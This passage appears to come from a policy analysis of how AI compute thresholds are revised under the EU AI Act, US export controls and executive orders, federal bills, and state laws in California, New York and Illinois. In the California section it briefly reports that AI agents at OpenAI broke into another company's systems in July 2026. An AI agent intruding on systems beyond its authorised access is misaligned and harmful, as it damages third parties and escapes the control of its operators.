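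The Commission must also publish a list of all models with systemic risk and keep it current, subject to the protection of trade secrets. If the list showed many designated models below the threshold, the threshold would be too high. Many successful rebuttals would mean that it is too low, but the list does not show these because exempted models never appear on it. For outsiders to see both kinds of error, the Commission would also have to publish its rebuttal decisions, or at least the number of exemptions it grants.

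### The record since August 2024

Preparation began before the Act took effect. After negotiators reached agreement in December 2023, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's research service, began an internal study of the rules for general-purpose models and concluded from it that more scientific work was needed. In September 2024 the JRC set up a pool of 15 outside experts, which it ran until June 2025 with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

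France asked for a change while the experts were still working. *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) described a French government document that called for a new threshold, new criteria and new indicators by 2 August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models would start to apply. The threshold was still 10^25 on that date.

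MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the Commission would tell member states about its plan to update the threshold at a meeting of the European AI Board on 18 September 2025. France and Germany wanted the threshold raised to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has led international work on AI risks, supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism. They presumably wanted a fuller mechanism than Article 52, which already lets providers argue for an exception. The Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider plan to simplify the EU's digital rules.

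The experts' six studies appeared the following month, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). They covered training compute, how to define a general-purpose model, when a modified model becomes a new one, how to recognise high-impact capabilities, what safety benchmarks can show, and how to measure a model's reach. The studies therefore dealt with the tests needed for designation as well as the compute figure. The Joint Research Centre (2025) presented them as a scientific basis for applying the Act, but none of them represents the Commission's position.

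According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission drew up an internal list in early February 2026 of the secondary legislation it wanted to work on that year. A review of the compute threshold was among the priorities, although the procedural rules for enforcement came first. The Commission planned to set aside the criteria for systemic risk, along with energy reporting and codes of practice, but it was unclear whether this ruled out adopting them in 2026. Article 51(3) sets no date, so the Commission can decide when to take up the work it covers.

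On 9 April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, despite the priority review and calls for an update from experts and EU governments. He expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the coming months. The Commission needed to adopt a delegated act by about the start of May to have a new threshold in force by 2 August, when its enforcement powers began. If Parliament or the Council extended the objection period, the deadline was about the start of February.

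Parliament and the Council could have changed the threshold themselves that summer, when they passed a law amending the AI Act on 8 July. The law entered into force on 27 July. Its text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amends Article 50 and then Article 56, leaving Articles 51 and 52 unchanged. This fits the Commission's earlier wish to keep the threshold out of the simplification package. The Commission's consolidated version of the Act, dated 27 July, still has 10^25, though it would not yet include a delegated act still in its objection period.

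| Party | Date | What it wanted | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | January 2025 | A new threshold, criteria and indicators by August 2025 | Up, according to the September report |
| France and Germany | September 2025 | Fewer burdens on local companies | Up |
| Bengio and other experts | September 2025 | A revision with a rebuttal mechanism | Not specified |
| Erben and colleagues | October 2025 | 10^26, with a review twice a year | Up |
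| European Commission | September 2025 to April 2026 | A plan to update, then a review without a commitment | Not specified, but its published aim implies up |

None of these parties asked for a lower threshold. Companies and governments that want lighter rules have a clear interest in raising it. The case for lowering it depends on dangers from less advanced models, but the Act's definition refers to the most advanced models, so it gives that case little support.

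### The argument for 10^26

Ansari calls the study by Erben and colleagues the most technically detailed defence of the threshold regime. It is also the main argument for changing the 10^25 threshold. Erben and colleagues would use compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which a regulator could examine closely. They believe the current threshold catches too many models, including models from earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk.

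They argue that if each assessment takes skilled staff and time, a threshold that catches hundreds of models will spread the regulator's work too thinly. The concern is realistic. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 announced models above 10^25 by June 2025, so the unit would have had about one person for each. The July 2026 amendment requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, subject to the budget. But it also makes the office responsible for many AI systems that companies build on their own models, and for AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines.

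The study's forecast of the number of models is much less certain. For three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, its confidence intervals for the total above 10^25 run from 25 models to 2,007. A unit of 36 people could examine 25 models with some care but not 2,007, so the capacity argument is strong only if the real number is well above the bottom of that range.

The figure of 10^26 is consistent with the growth of the largest training runs. A threshold set at 10^25 in August 2024 and raised 4.1-fold a year would have reached 10^26 around March 2026. If the Commission had started drafting when the study came out, the new threshold would have taken effect between April and October 2026, by the estimate above.

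Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort. They accept that abilities first seen in the largest models will become available with less compute, but a lower threshold would also cover many old models, and the law might then need extra conditions, such as a model's development date. They would rather handle the spread of abilities by other means. This preference follows from the purpose they chose for the threshold, and they acknowledge that covering every model at a given level of capability would require lowering it.

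Their case also assumes that training compute is growing faster than algorithmic efficiency, although they call the measurement highly uncertain. If efficiency grew faster, they write, the threshold might have to fall. The newer estimates put efficiency gains at 6× a year or more, which already exceeds the roughly fourfold growth in compute. The recommendation could still hold, because the leading developers use the better methods too and may still produce the best models with the largest runs. But faster efficiency gains make it more likely that a model trained with well under 10^26 operations will equal a recent leader.

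Anthropic's 2026 models are a more direct problem for a threshold of 10^26. If McCandlish is right that most of them used less than 10^26 operations, and the total stays below that under the EU's broader counting rule, the threshold would exclude most of the year's new models from a leading developer. A threshold meant to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models should include them. His statement can't settle the matter without compute totals, which the Commission should obtain before it raises the threshold to 10^26.

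Erben and colleagues reply in general terms that the threshold doesn't have to be perfect, because the Commission can designate the models it misses. The Commission does have that legal power, but relying on it shifts work from providers to the Commission. With the threshold at 10^25, the provider of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations must notify the Commission and, if it wants an exemption, show that the model is harmless. With the threshold at 10^26, the Commission would have to find that model itself and show that it is as capable as the leading models. Kumar and Manning forecast that roughly half of the models above 10^25 at the end of 2028 will fall between the two thresholds. Raising the threshold would therefore reduce the Commission's routine work but add to the work that is hardest for a small staff.

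### Adaptability and legal certainty

Bertuzzi presents the threshold as an early test of whether the Act can keep up with the market while remaining predictable. These aims conflict most when a threshold falls. Companies that planned a model under the old threshold then have to assess its risks and secure its parameters, perhaps after they have released it. Raising the threshold removes duties, so companies seldom complain, even though some will have paid for compliance they no longer need. Concern for legal certainty therefore makes it easier to raise the threshold than to lower it, whatever the evidence on risk.

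The law is also unpredictable when the threshold stays the same but everyone expects it to change. For example, a company that planned a training run of 4 × 10^25 operations in early 2026, for release in the autumn, would have had to notify the Commission and prepare for the heavier duties under the existing rule. It would also have known that governments were pressing for a higher threshold and that the Commission had put a review on its list. A delegated act might have freed the company from those duties just before release, or might never have come. A firm decision to keep 10^25 for two years would have been better for the company than a review with no date.

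Erben and colleagues suggest ways to make threshold changes easier for developers to plan for. The regulator could publish a non-binding range for future thresholds, based on growth of four to five times a year. Training runs usually take two to six months, and a company that knew the range before starting one could estimate whether its model would be covered at the end. The regulator could also set a minimum period between changes, with an emergency procedure for sudden breakthroughs.

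Changing the threshold twice a year would be hard under the EU's procedure. The objection period alone can last six months, so the Commission might have to start drafting its next number before the last one had taken effect. An annual change, announced with a forecast for the following year, is more realistic. The Commission could still review the evidence twice a year, or continuously through the AI Office as Erben and colleagues also recommend, and adopt a new act only when the number was clearly wrong. Under continuous assessment, however, developers that know the regulator is watching can time what they disclose about their largest runs to influence the threshold. They could do the same under a rule that ties the threshold directly to the largest known run.

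For emergencies, designation works better than a delegated act because it applies immediately to one dangerous model without disrupting other providers' plans. But it is the least predictable part of the system for providers, who have to guess how the Commission will weigh a model's users, tools, autonomy and test results. Clearer criteria would help providers prepare and help the Commission defend its decisions.

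The priorities in the February 2026 list were therefore poorly ordered. If the Commission raises the threshold before it finishes the criteria for systemic risk, it removes automatic coverage before the substitute is ready. It can avoid this without losing time, because it may amend both the compute figure and Annex XIII by delegated act under Article 97. It could prepare the two changes together and bring them into force on the same day.

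## US federal rulemaking, from computer exports to AI models

The US government has changed a computing threshold far more often than the EU has, although not for AI. It requires a licence to export fast computers to countries such as China and Russia, because weapons designers there could use them. It raised the speed threshold for this requirement almost a thousandfold between 1992 and 2002, and changed the unit of measurement in 2006. It first set compute thresholds for AI models in 2023. The main one has always been 10^26 operations. The executive branch adopted that figure in two instruments, neither of which lasted beyond May 2025.

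### How the limit on computer exports rose

US export controls on computers used to be set in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), which measures speed instead of total computation. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, the Commerce Department in 1992 required an export licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS. Only a few supercomputers existed then, and US firms made almost all of them. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so exporting one would have required a licence under the 1992 threshold.

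From 1996, the government sorted countries into four tiers by risk. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, and had a lower threshold for military buyers than for civilian ones. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, Congress also required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If the Commerce, Defense, State or Energy Department objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence.

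The president could raise this notice level, but only 180 days after sending Congress a report. The report had to cover whether other countries sold computers of the speeds in question, what military uses these computers had, and how those uses would affect US security.

The table shows the thresholds for tier 3 countries. The dates come mainly from McLoughlin and Fergusson and from a set of official export notices headed *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006). The Bureau of Export Administration (2002) gives the date for 190,000 MTOPS.

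| Announced | Fully in force | Licence needed above | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 1992 | 195 MTOPS | – |
| 1994 | 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | – |
| October 1995 | January 1996 | 2,000 (military), 7,000 (civilian) | Under 4 months |
| July 1999 | Early 2000 | 6,500 (military), 12,300 (civilian) | About 6 months |
| February 2000 | August 2000 | 12,500 (military), 20,000 (civilian) | Over 6 months |
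| August 2000 | 26 February 2001 | 28,000 MTOPS | Almost 7 months |
| January 2001 | 20 March 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 10 weeks |
| January 2002 | 3 March 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 60 days |
| February 2006 | 24 April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | 80 days |

The threshold rose about 970-fold, from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS, an average of one doubling a year. But it stayed the same for more than three years after January 1996, and then changed five times in two and a half years.

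### What delayed the changes

The Commerce Department could change the licence threshold as soon as it published a rule, but changes to the notice level took effect only after Congress's 180-day waiting period. In August 2000, President Clinton announced that both would rise to 28,000 MTOPS. The new licence threshold applied from 13 October, while the notice level stayed at 12,500 until 26 February 2001. By then, the Commerce Department had already raised the licence threshold again, to 85,000. The notice level stayed at 28,000 for 22 days before it was replaced.

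Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000. (McLoughlin and Fergusson at one point give the earlier wait as 120 days, which was actually the period for moving a country out of tier 3.) *High Performance Computers* (2001), a chapter of a government report on export controls, committed the administration to reviewing the thresholds every six months while it looked for a better measure. Under the original wait, each review would have come due just as the previous change took effect.

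The United States also coordinates its export limits with other countries through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group that had 33 members in 2002 and sets its thresholds by consensus. In January 2002 the United States raised its threshold to 190,000 MTOPS on its own, while the group's was still 28,000. This gave American manufacturers an advantage over competitors in allied countries, and State Department officials worried that it would make agreement on other exports harder to reach.

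Frequent changes also left outdated numbers in the regulations. One procedural section still used a figure of 500 MTOPS until 2006, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, cleaned up its regulations. The bureau admitted it had "repeatedly overlooked" this figure when it raised the others. An AI law that repeats its compute threshold in several places could easily have the same problem.

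### What the auditors found

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined these changes for eight years and kept finding that the government had not justified them properly. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) covered the threshold increase of January 1996. The government had relied on a Stanford University study, which concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control. The study offered no empirical evidence for this and did not assess how countries of concern could use the machines, although the government had asked for that. The Defense Department made no threat assessment because nobody had told it to. The Energy Department finished a study of the effect on foreign nuclear programmes two and a half years after the thresholds changed. Meanwhile, the number of export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995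 to 42 in 1997.

The increase to 190,000 MTOPS had an even weaker basis. The president's report predicted that ten companies would soon sell servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, which would run at about that speed. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the prediction came from the computer industry, whose lobbying group had asked for the change. GAO contacted all ten companies and found that only one made such a server. Senior Commerce Department officials told GAO that the department lacked the resources to check the industry's claims.

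The auditors also looked at what the computers could do. In 2001, the agency that runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories had concluded that a machine of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help Chinese weapons designers. The new threshold was 19 times that, at 190,000 MTOPS. Computers at or below it could handle 98 per cent of the Defense Department's own military computing. Defense officials said they had based the figure on the market and on what they thought they could control, not on military uses.

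The State Department accepted that the report had gaps but still supported the increase, because other countries could link smaller computers together to get the same power. If so, the limit would do little to keep that power from them, but the Defense Department had concluded in October 2001 that linked computers didn't match a single high-performance machine. The case for urgent relief was also weak, because in 2001 companies applied for only 16 licences for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and the Commerce Department approved 15 of them.

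In the president's reports, the export threshold rose as more powerful computers became too widely available to control, but the law also required an explanation of which military abilities each increase would give an adversary. The AI laws contain the same disagreement about what a threshold is for.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) had found the January 2001 changes inadequately justified, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the report on the 0.75 figure did not fully meet the law's three requirements either. None of these findings stopped an increase. The 1998 law required presidents to give reasons, but a report started the waiting period even if it was inadequate.

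### Why the old unit failed

One problem was clustering, in which many ordinary computers work together on a single task. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that anyone could buy. The licence threshold was then 28,000, and no single part came near it. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that ignoring clustering led to "a false sense of security". But clusters were harder to run than purpose-built machines because their owners had to do much of the scheduling and data handling by hand. A compute threshold that applies to one AI model at a time has a similar gap when a developer combines several models.

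MTOPS also ranked computers badly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the formula counted operations on short numbers, which cheap chips had started to perform in large quantities for sound and video. It therefore overstated the scientific ability of computers built with those chips by up to a factor of two. It also underrated vector computers, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and were more important for national security. As a result, a rack of ordinary processors got the same rating as a machine that military laboratories valued much more.

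The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits and weights them by type of processor. For a computer with one type of processor,

APP = w × R

where R is the peak speed in trillions of such operations per second, and w is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The unit is the weighted teraflop. An ordinary computer with a peak speed of 2 trillion operations per second scores 0.6 and falls below the threshold of 0.75, while a vector computer with the same speed scores 1.8 and needs a licence. The bureau chose 0.75 partly because China had already built clusters of ordinary processors that reached this level.

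This reform took more than ten years. The Stanford study called MTOPS a poor measure in 1995. In January 2001, Clinton recommended that the next administration ask Congress to repeal the 1998 law's requirements, and in 2002 the Commerce Department told GAO that replacing MTOPS would require a change in the statute. The House of Representatives rejected repeal in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207. The Wassenaar members agreed on the new formula in December 2005, and President Bush introduced it through the 1998 law's notice procedure. That procedure was still in use in June 2016, when the president sent Congress another report as the limit rose again, according to Visual Compliance's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*.

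AI regulators will probably need to change the unit at some point, as well as the numbers. The EU's counting rule already treats an 8-bit operation as equal to a 64-bit one, much as short operations counted toward MTOPS. A law that lets an agency change the number "10^26" but not the unit "operations" would solve only part of the problem.

### Executive Order 14110 and the reporting rule

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined which models and computing clusters the reporting requirement covered. The Secretary was to consult the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence on the definition, and then update it regularly.

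The Secretary could have raised or lowered the compute threshold, or replaced it with a different kind of test, without reporting to Congress or waiting for a fixed period. The department also had export officials with decades of experience in setting technical thresholds. But the arrangement rested only on an executive order, so any later president could end it.

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation to make the reporting duty permanent. Companies would report every quarter on large training runs and on clusters they had acquired or planned. The bureau revised one technical figure in the order, raising the network speed that helped define a large cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It kept the 10^26 threshold for models. The public comment period closed in October.

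The Commerce Department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Defense Production Act, on which the bureau had based its proposal, remained in force, but the revocation removed the instruction to use it for this purpose. In almost 15 months, nobody had used the updating power to change the model threshold. The department took more than ten of those months to issue its proposal, which kept the original threshold.

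### The export rule that followed open models

The bureau tried a very different method in its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule that it published on 15 January 2025. The rule dealt mainly with AI chips, but it also restricted exports of the parameters of the most advanced AI models. To find out whether it covered a model, an exporter had to go through four steps:

1. If the training took no more than 10^26 operations, the rule did not restrict the parameters.
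2. If the developer had already published the parameters, the rule did not restrict them either, however large the model was.
3. If the developer had kept them private, but the model was less powerful than the strongest open-weight model, the rule again imposed no restriction.
4. In all other cases, the exporter needed a licence unless an exception applied.

The third step made the rule adjust itself. If power means training compute, the threshold for closed models was

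T = max(10^26, P)

where P is the training compute of the strongest open-weight model. As long as P is 5 × 10^25, the threshold is 10^26, and a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations needs a licence. Suppose another company then publishes a model trained with 4 × 10^26. The threshold rises to 4 × 10^26 the same day. The closed model no longer needs a licence, but one trained with 6 × 10^26 still does. No official has to draft a new rule, and Congress doesn't have to receive a report.

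The reasoning is the same as the foreign availability argument for computers. Restricting the export of a model achieves little if a foreign government can download a better one. But the evidence is much easier to check for models. In 2002 the government relied on a forecast that ten companies would sell a certain server, whereas anyone can confirm that a model's parameters have been published.

Deciding which of two models is more powerful can be harder. Some open-weight models from DeepSeek perform far better than their training compute suggests. Such a model does not change the threshold if regulators compare training compute, but it could exempt many larger closed models from licensing at once if they compare test results. If they compare only cyber capability, where open-weight models trail closed ones by about half a year, a new closed model would need a licence for only about that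 long.

The adjustment also can't lower the threshold. P can't fall, because nobody can recall published parameters, and the threshold can't drop below 10^26 however efficient training becomes. A closed model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would stay unrestricted even if it were the most capable model in the world. Any developer, including a Chinese one, could loosen US controls by publishing a strong enough model.

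These weaknesses matter less in an export rule than they would in a safety law. Keeping a model from an adversary has little value once the adversary has a better one. But the release of one dangerous model doesn't make others safe, so a law that requires testing or incident reports shouldn't stop applying to a model just because someone has published another of similar power.

The mechanism was never tested, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most companies had to start complying. It objected to the burden on American companies and to how the rule ranked friendly countries, but not specifically to the open-weight link.

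### A threshold that only Congress can move

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal took the opposite approach in September 2025. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would create a testing programme at the Energy Department for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data or model parameters on request. Nobody could release a covered system without complying, and the penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day.

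The Energy Secretary could propose a rule redefining a covered system, with a higher or lower training compute threshold or none at all. The new definition would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. That requires a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto, so it would be about as hard as passing a new law. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes this as lawmakers reserving the right to decide when to recalibrate the threshold.

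A reasonable argument for this is that the duties are heavy, with no exemption for small companies, so a Secretary who lowered the threshold tenfold could suddenly stop many developers from releasing their models. Elected members of Congress would have to be accountable for a decision of that size. The Secretary would also have good evidence to give them, since the department would have tested the leading systems itself. It would also have to send Congress an updated plan for permanent oversight every year that accounts for improvements in algorithmic efficiency.

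If Congress did nothing, this bill would leave the old threshold in force, whereas under the 1998 computer law a change took effect unless Congress acted to stop it. Congress left the MTOPS requirements in place for years after a president, his officials and Congress's own auditors had called the measure outdated. Because every correction to the AI threshold would need a vote, it would probably stay at 10^26 for most of the programme's seven years, after which the programme ends unless Congress renews it.

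### A classified threshold at the National Security Agency

The Trump administration's own executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* of 2 June 2026, has no compute figure. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. It also required them to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials.

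Participation is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

This process could respond faster than any other federal mechanism that leaves the decision to an official. If a model trained with 10^24 operations was excellent at breaking into networks, the director could designate it without amending any text. The NSA also knows more about cyberattacks than almost any other body. But the process covers no other danger, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would qualify only if it was also good at hacking.

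The public can't check any of this. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, warns that classification lets the government widen or narrow its review without public notice or consultation. Secrecy is useful because developers can't train their models on tests they haven't seen, and published tests could show attackers which abilities matter. That justifies keeping the tasks secret, but not every change in the threshold, because the director could announce that the standard had become stricter without revealing any tasks.

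The secrecy is less of a problem for developers because the scheme is voluntary and the order does not penalize them for guessing wrong. If Congress later attached mandatory duties to the same designation, companies would need to know the standard in advance, or at least have a right to a quick answer and a way to challenge it.

### The FRONTIER Act's one-way power

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains the most detailed federal updating clause. Representative Obernolte introduced the bill in July 2026. The House sent it to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill defines a frontier model by the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations and adds two levels of company size, measured over the previous 36 months. A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. A very large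 one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. Large developers must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit, and licensed outside organisations must assess the very large ones.

The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security change the compute and money thresholds by regulation. Each threshold should include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. The Under Secretary must consider algorithmic and hardware efficiency, training costs, inflation and the effect on companies. The Under Secretary must also review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the conclusion with reasons. A new threshold needs a public comment period and can take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule.

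However, the Under Secretary may only increase the thresholds. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the office of Representative Trahan, one of the bill's supporters, describes the power the same way. This limit conflicts with the bill's own standard. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls sixfold a year, a model could reach the ability that once took 10^26 operations with about 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. At the first required review, the Under Secretary might find that many models below the threshold now presented catastrophic risk. Meeting the standard would then mean lowering the threshold, but the Under Secretary could only leave it at 10^26 and ask Congress to act.

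The 180-day delay is also odd because the power can only raise thresholds, and companies need little time to prepare for fewer duties. If drafting and public comment take six to twelve months, a higher threshold would take effect 12 to 18 months after work on it began. At the recent rate, the largest training runs grow about 4-fold to 8-fold in that time, so the Under Secretary would have to allow for that growth when choosing the new threshold.

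A future administration that disliked the law could use the power to weaken it. An Under Secretary who raised the threshold to 10^28 would have to justify that figure under the bill's standard, and a court might reject it. But if the increase survived, it isn't clear that a later Under Secretary could undo it. Repealing the regulation might restore the 10^26 threshold, or a court might treat the repeal as a decrease that the bill doesn't allow.

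Inflation gradually pushes smaller companies over the money thresholds, which is a good reason to let an agency raise those thresholds more easily than it lowers them. The case for treating compute the same way is much weaker. The bill's drafters may have wanted to assure companies that no official could extend the law to them without a vote in Congress. They could have done that by barring the agency from lowering the money thresholds, while letting it move the compute figure in either direction. Lowering the compute figure would then have subjected more of the big developers' models to the heavier duties without extending those duties to small companies.

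### Speed, expertise, accountability and survival

| Instrument | Speed | Expertise | Accountability | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer export law of 1998 | 60 days after a report, originally 180 | Four departments, but too few resources to check industry claims | Reports to Congress and GAO audits, without an automatic veto | Still in use under a third president in 2016 |
| Executive Order 14110 | No fixed wait, but ten months to a proposal | Commerce Department, with security agencies | Public comment on the proposed rule | Revoked after less than 15 months |
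| Export rule of January 2025 | Immediate once a stronger open model appears | Needed only to compare models | No official decides each change | Withdrawn after four months |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | As slow as passing a law | Energy Department, using its own tests | A vote in Congress | Would need repeal, but expires after seven years |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Whenever the NSA director decides | Strong on cyberattacks only | Classified, without public notice | Any president can revoke it |
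| FRONTIER Act | At least 180 days after a final rule | New office at the Commerce Department | Public comment and published reasons | Would need repeal, but officials could weaken it |

The legal instruments that can be updated fastest are mostly the ones a new president can most easily remove. Executive Order 14110 was issued and revoked without a vote in Congress. A statute is harder to remove, as the computer export law shows. Clinton had come to support ending the controls by January 2001 but kept them because the law required him to, and his successor's administration still had to follow the notice procedure five years later.

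Congress could pass a statute that allows faster updates than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. It could let an agency raise or lower the compute threshold after publishing its evidence, and give itself 60 days to object. This would be close to the computer export procedure as it stood after October 2000, but with an explicit power to lower the figure. Elected members would stay involved without every update having to wait for a vote.

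The agency would also need the means to do its own tests. In 2002, the Commerce Department had the legal power, a list of questions from Congress and an auditor checking its answers, but it still accepted the industry's forecast because it lacked the resources to investigate. An AI regulator without those resources would depend on developers for both the compute figures and the evidence of danger, and it would hear mostly from companies that wanted the threshold raised.

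## California, New York and Illinois: annual review and new legislation

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the compute threshold but leaves the decision on any change to the legislature. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the department must assess the law's main definitions and recommend whether to change them. In July 2026, before the first review was due, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems, and the state concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. The governor then ordered a separate set of recommendations, which arrived within two months.

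### The yearly review

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists three definitions for the department to assess and states the purpose of each. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced ones. The law's findings mention both fixed harms and the moving frontier, but the review clause requires the department to keep up with the frontier, which suggests a higher threshold as long as the largest training runs keep growing. On a literal reading, a model that is cheap to train and well behind the leaders falls outside all three definitions, even if it can help with a cyberattack.

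The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis legislative staff wrote for lawmakers before the final votes, says that the compute needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm may fall as training becomes more efficient. It also says that the department may recommend criteria other than compute and revenue, such as a model's capabilities.

Even a department concerned only with frontier models may have to recommend a lower compute threshold to cover efficient leading models such as those McCandlish described.

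The department must also consider how early a developer can tell whether the law applies to it, how simple the definitions are, and whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered. These criteria favour a new numerical threshold, or the two-step design that starts with one, over a capability test alone.

One criterion requires the department to align its recommendation with any similar definition in federal law or regulation, as far as SB 53's purposes allow. If Congress set a threshold of 10^27 operations, for example, the department would have to recommend the same figure unless it could show that doing so would leave out models at the frontier.

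The department has to take input from academics, industry, open-source developers and other government bodies. But the review clause gives it no power to demand training compute totals, and developers don't have to publish them. The department may therefore have to recommend a threshold without knowing how much compute the leading models used.

### Why the department can only advise

Earlier proposals would have given officials more power. SB 1047 would have let an agency reset the compute figures each year. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by rulemaking, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That definition included the compute threshold, so the attorney general could probably have changed the number without a vote. In September 2025, to address opponents' concerns,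 the bill's author and the legislature replaced this power with the department's yearly advice.

The expert group that Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 had recommended mechanisms to update specific numbers and also "to change the metrics altogether". SB 53 follows this recommendation only in part, because the department may propose any kind of definition but no official can adopt one.

Lawyers at National Law Review expect these reviews to change the law's scope, but that depends on what the legislature does with them. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists the lack of "updateability" among the reasons the law would be a poor model for Congress. ARI acknowledges that California's legislature is very active and passes hundreds of substantive bills a year. Yearly advice therefore has a better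 chance of being acted on there than in Congress, which kept an outdated measure of computer speed in law for years.

An active legislature can change the threshold, but that doesn't make a change likely. The companies and trade groups that objected to SB 53 can lobby against each recommendation, and the old threshold stays if the legislature does nothing. If the department's figure took effect unless the legislature rejected it, opponents would have to persuade the legislature to act.

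A proposed California ballot initiative, the Attorney General's *AI Worker Protection*, starts from the same 10^26 figure but would let a commission adjust it by regulation.

### The earliest dates for a change

The department can send its recommendations at any time up to the deadline, and legislators don't have to wait for them. Under the state constitution, a committee normally can't hear a bill until 30 days after it is introduced. An ordinary law passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028. An urgency measure, which needs a two-thirds vote in each house, takes effect as soon as the governor signs it.

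| Step | Ordinary bill | Urgency bill |
|---|---|---|
| A legislator introduces the bill | From 7 December 2026 | From 7 December 2026 |
| The department sends its first recommendations | By 1 January 2027 | By 1 January 2027 |
| A committee can hear the bill | About 7 January 2027 | About 7 January 2027, or earlier if three-quarters of the house agree |
| Both houses vote and the governor signs | During 2027 | Early 2027 at best |
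| The new definition takes effect | 1 January 2028 | On signing |

By January 2028, 27 months will have passed since California's threshold was signed into law. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in September 2025 will then take about 1.8 × 10^24. If the largest training runs grow 4.1-fold a year over the same period, they will become about 24 times larger.

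Later cycles would have the same delay. A recommendation made on 1 January normally becomes law a year later, so a figure that matches the evidence when the department writes its report will be a year old when it takes effect. The department could recommend the figure it expects to be right a year ahead. It could also propose a schedule of figures for several years, so that one vote would cover them all.

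### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois also wrote 10^26 into their statutes, so legislators would ordinarily change it by passing another statute. An agency could change the number only if the legislature had clearly given it that power. A general power to make rules for carrying out a law usually covers details such as the form of an incident report, not a number in a definition.

Mondaq's comparison of the three laws describes oversight and enforcement powers for Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general. It mentions no yearly review of the definitions, power to adjust the threshold or expiry date in either New York's or Illinois's law. This omission is weak evidence that the laws lack these provisions, because law-firm summaries focus on companies' duties and often leave out procedural sections.

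Governor Hochul signed an amended RAISE Act, with a rewritten definition, only 98 days after she signed the original. But the amendment was meant to match California's law, so its speed is weak evidence of how New York would handle a disputed proposal to change the 10^26 threshold.

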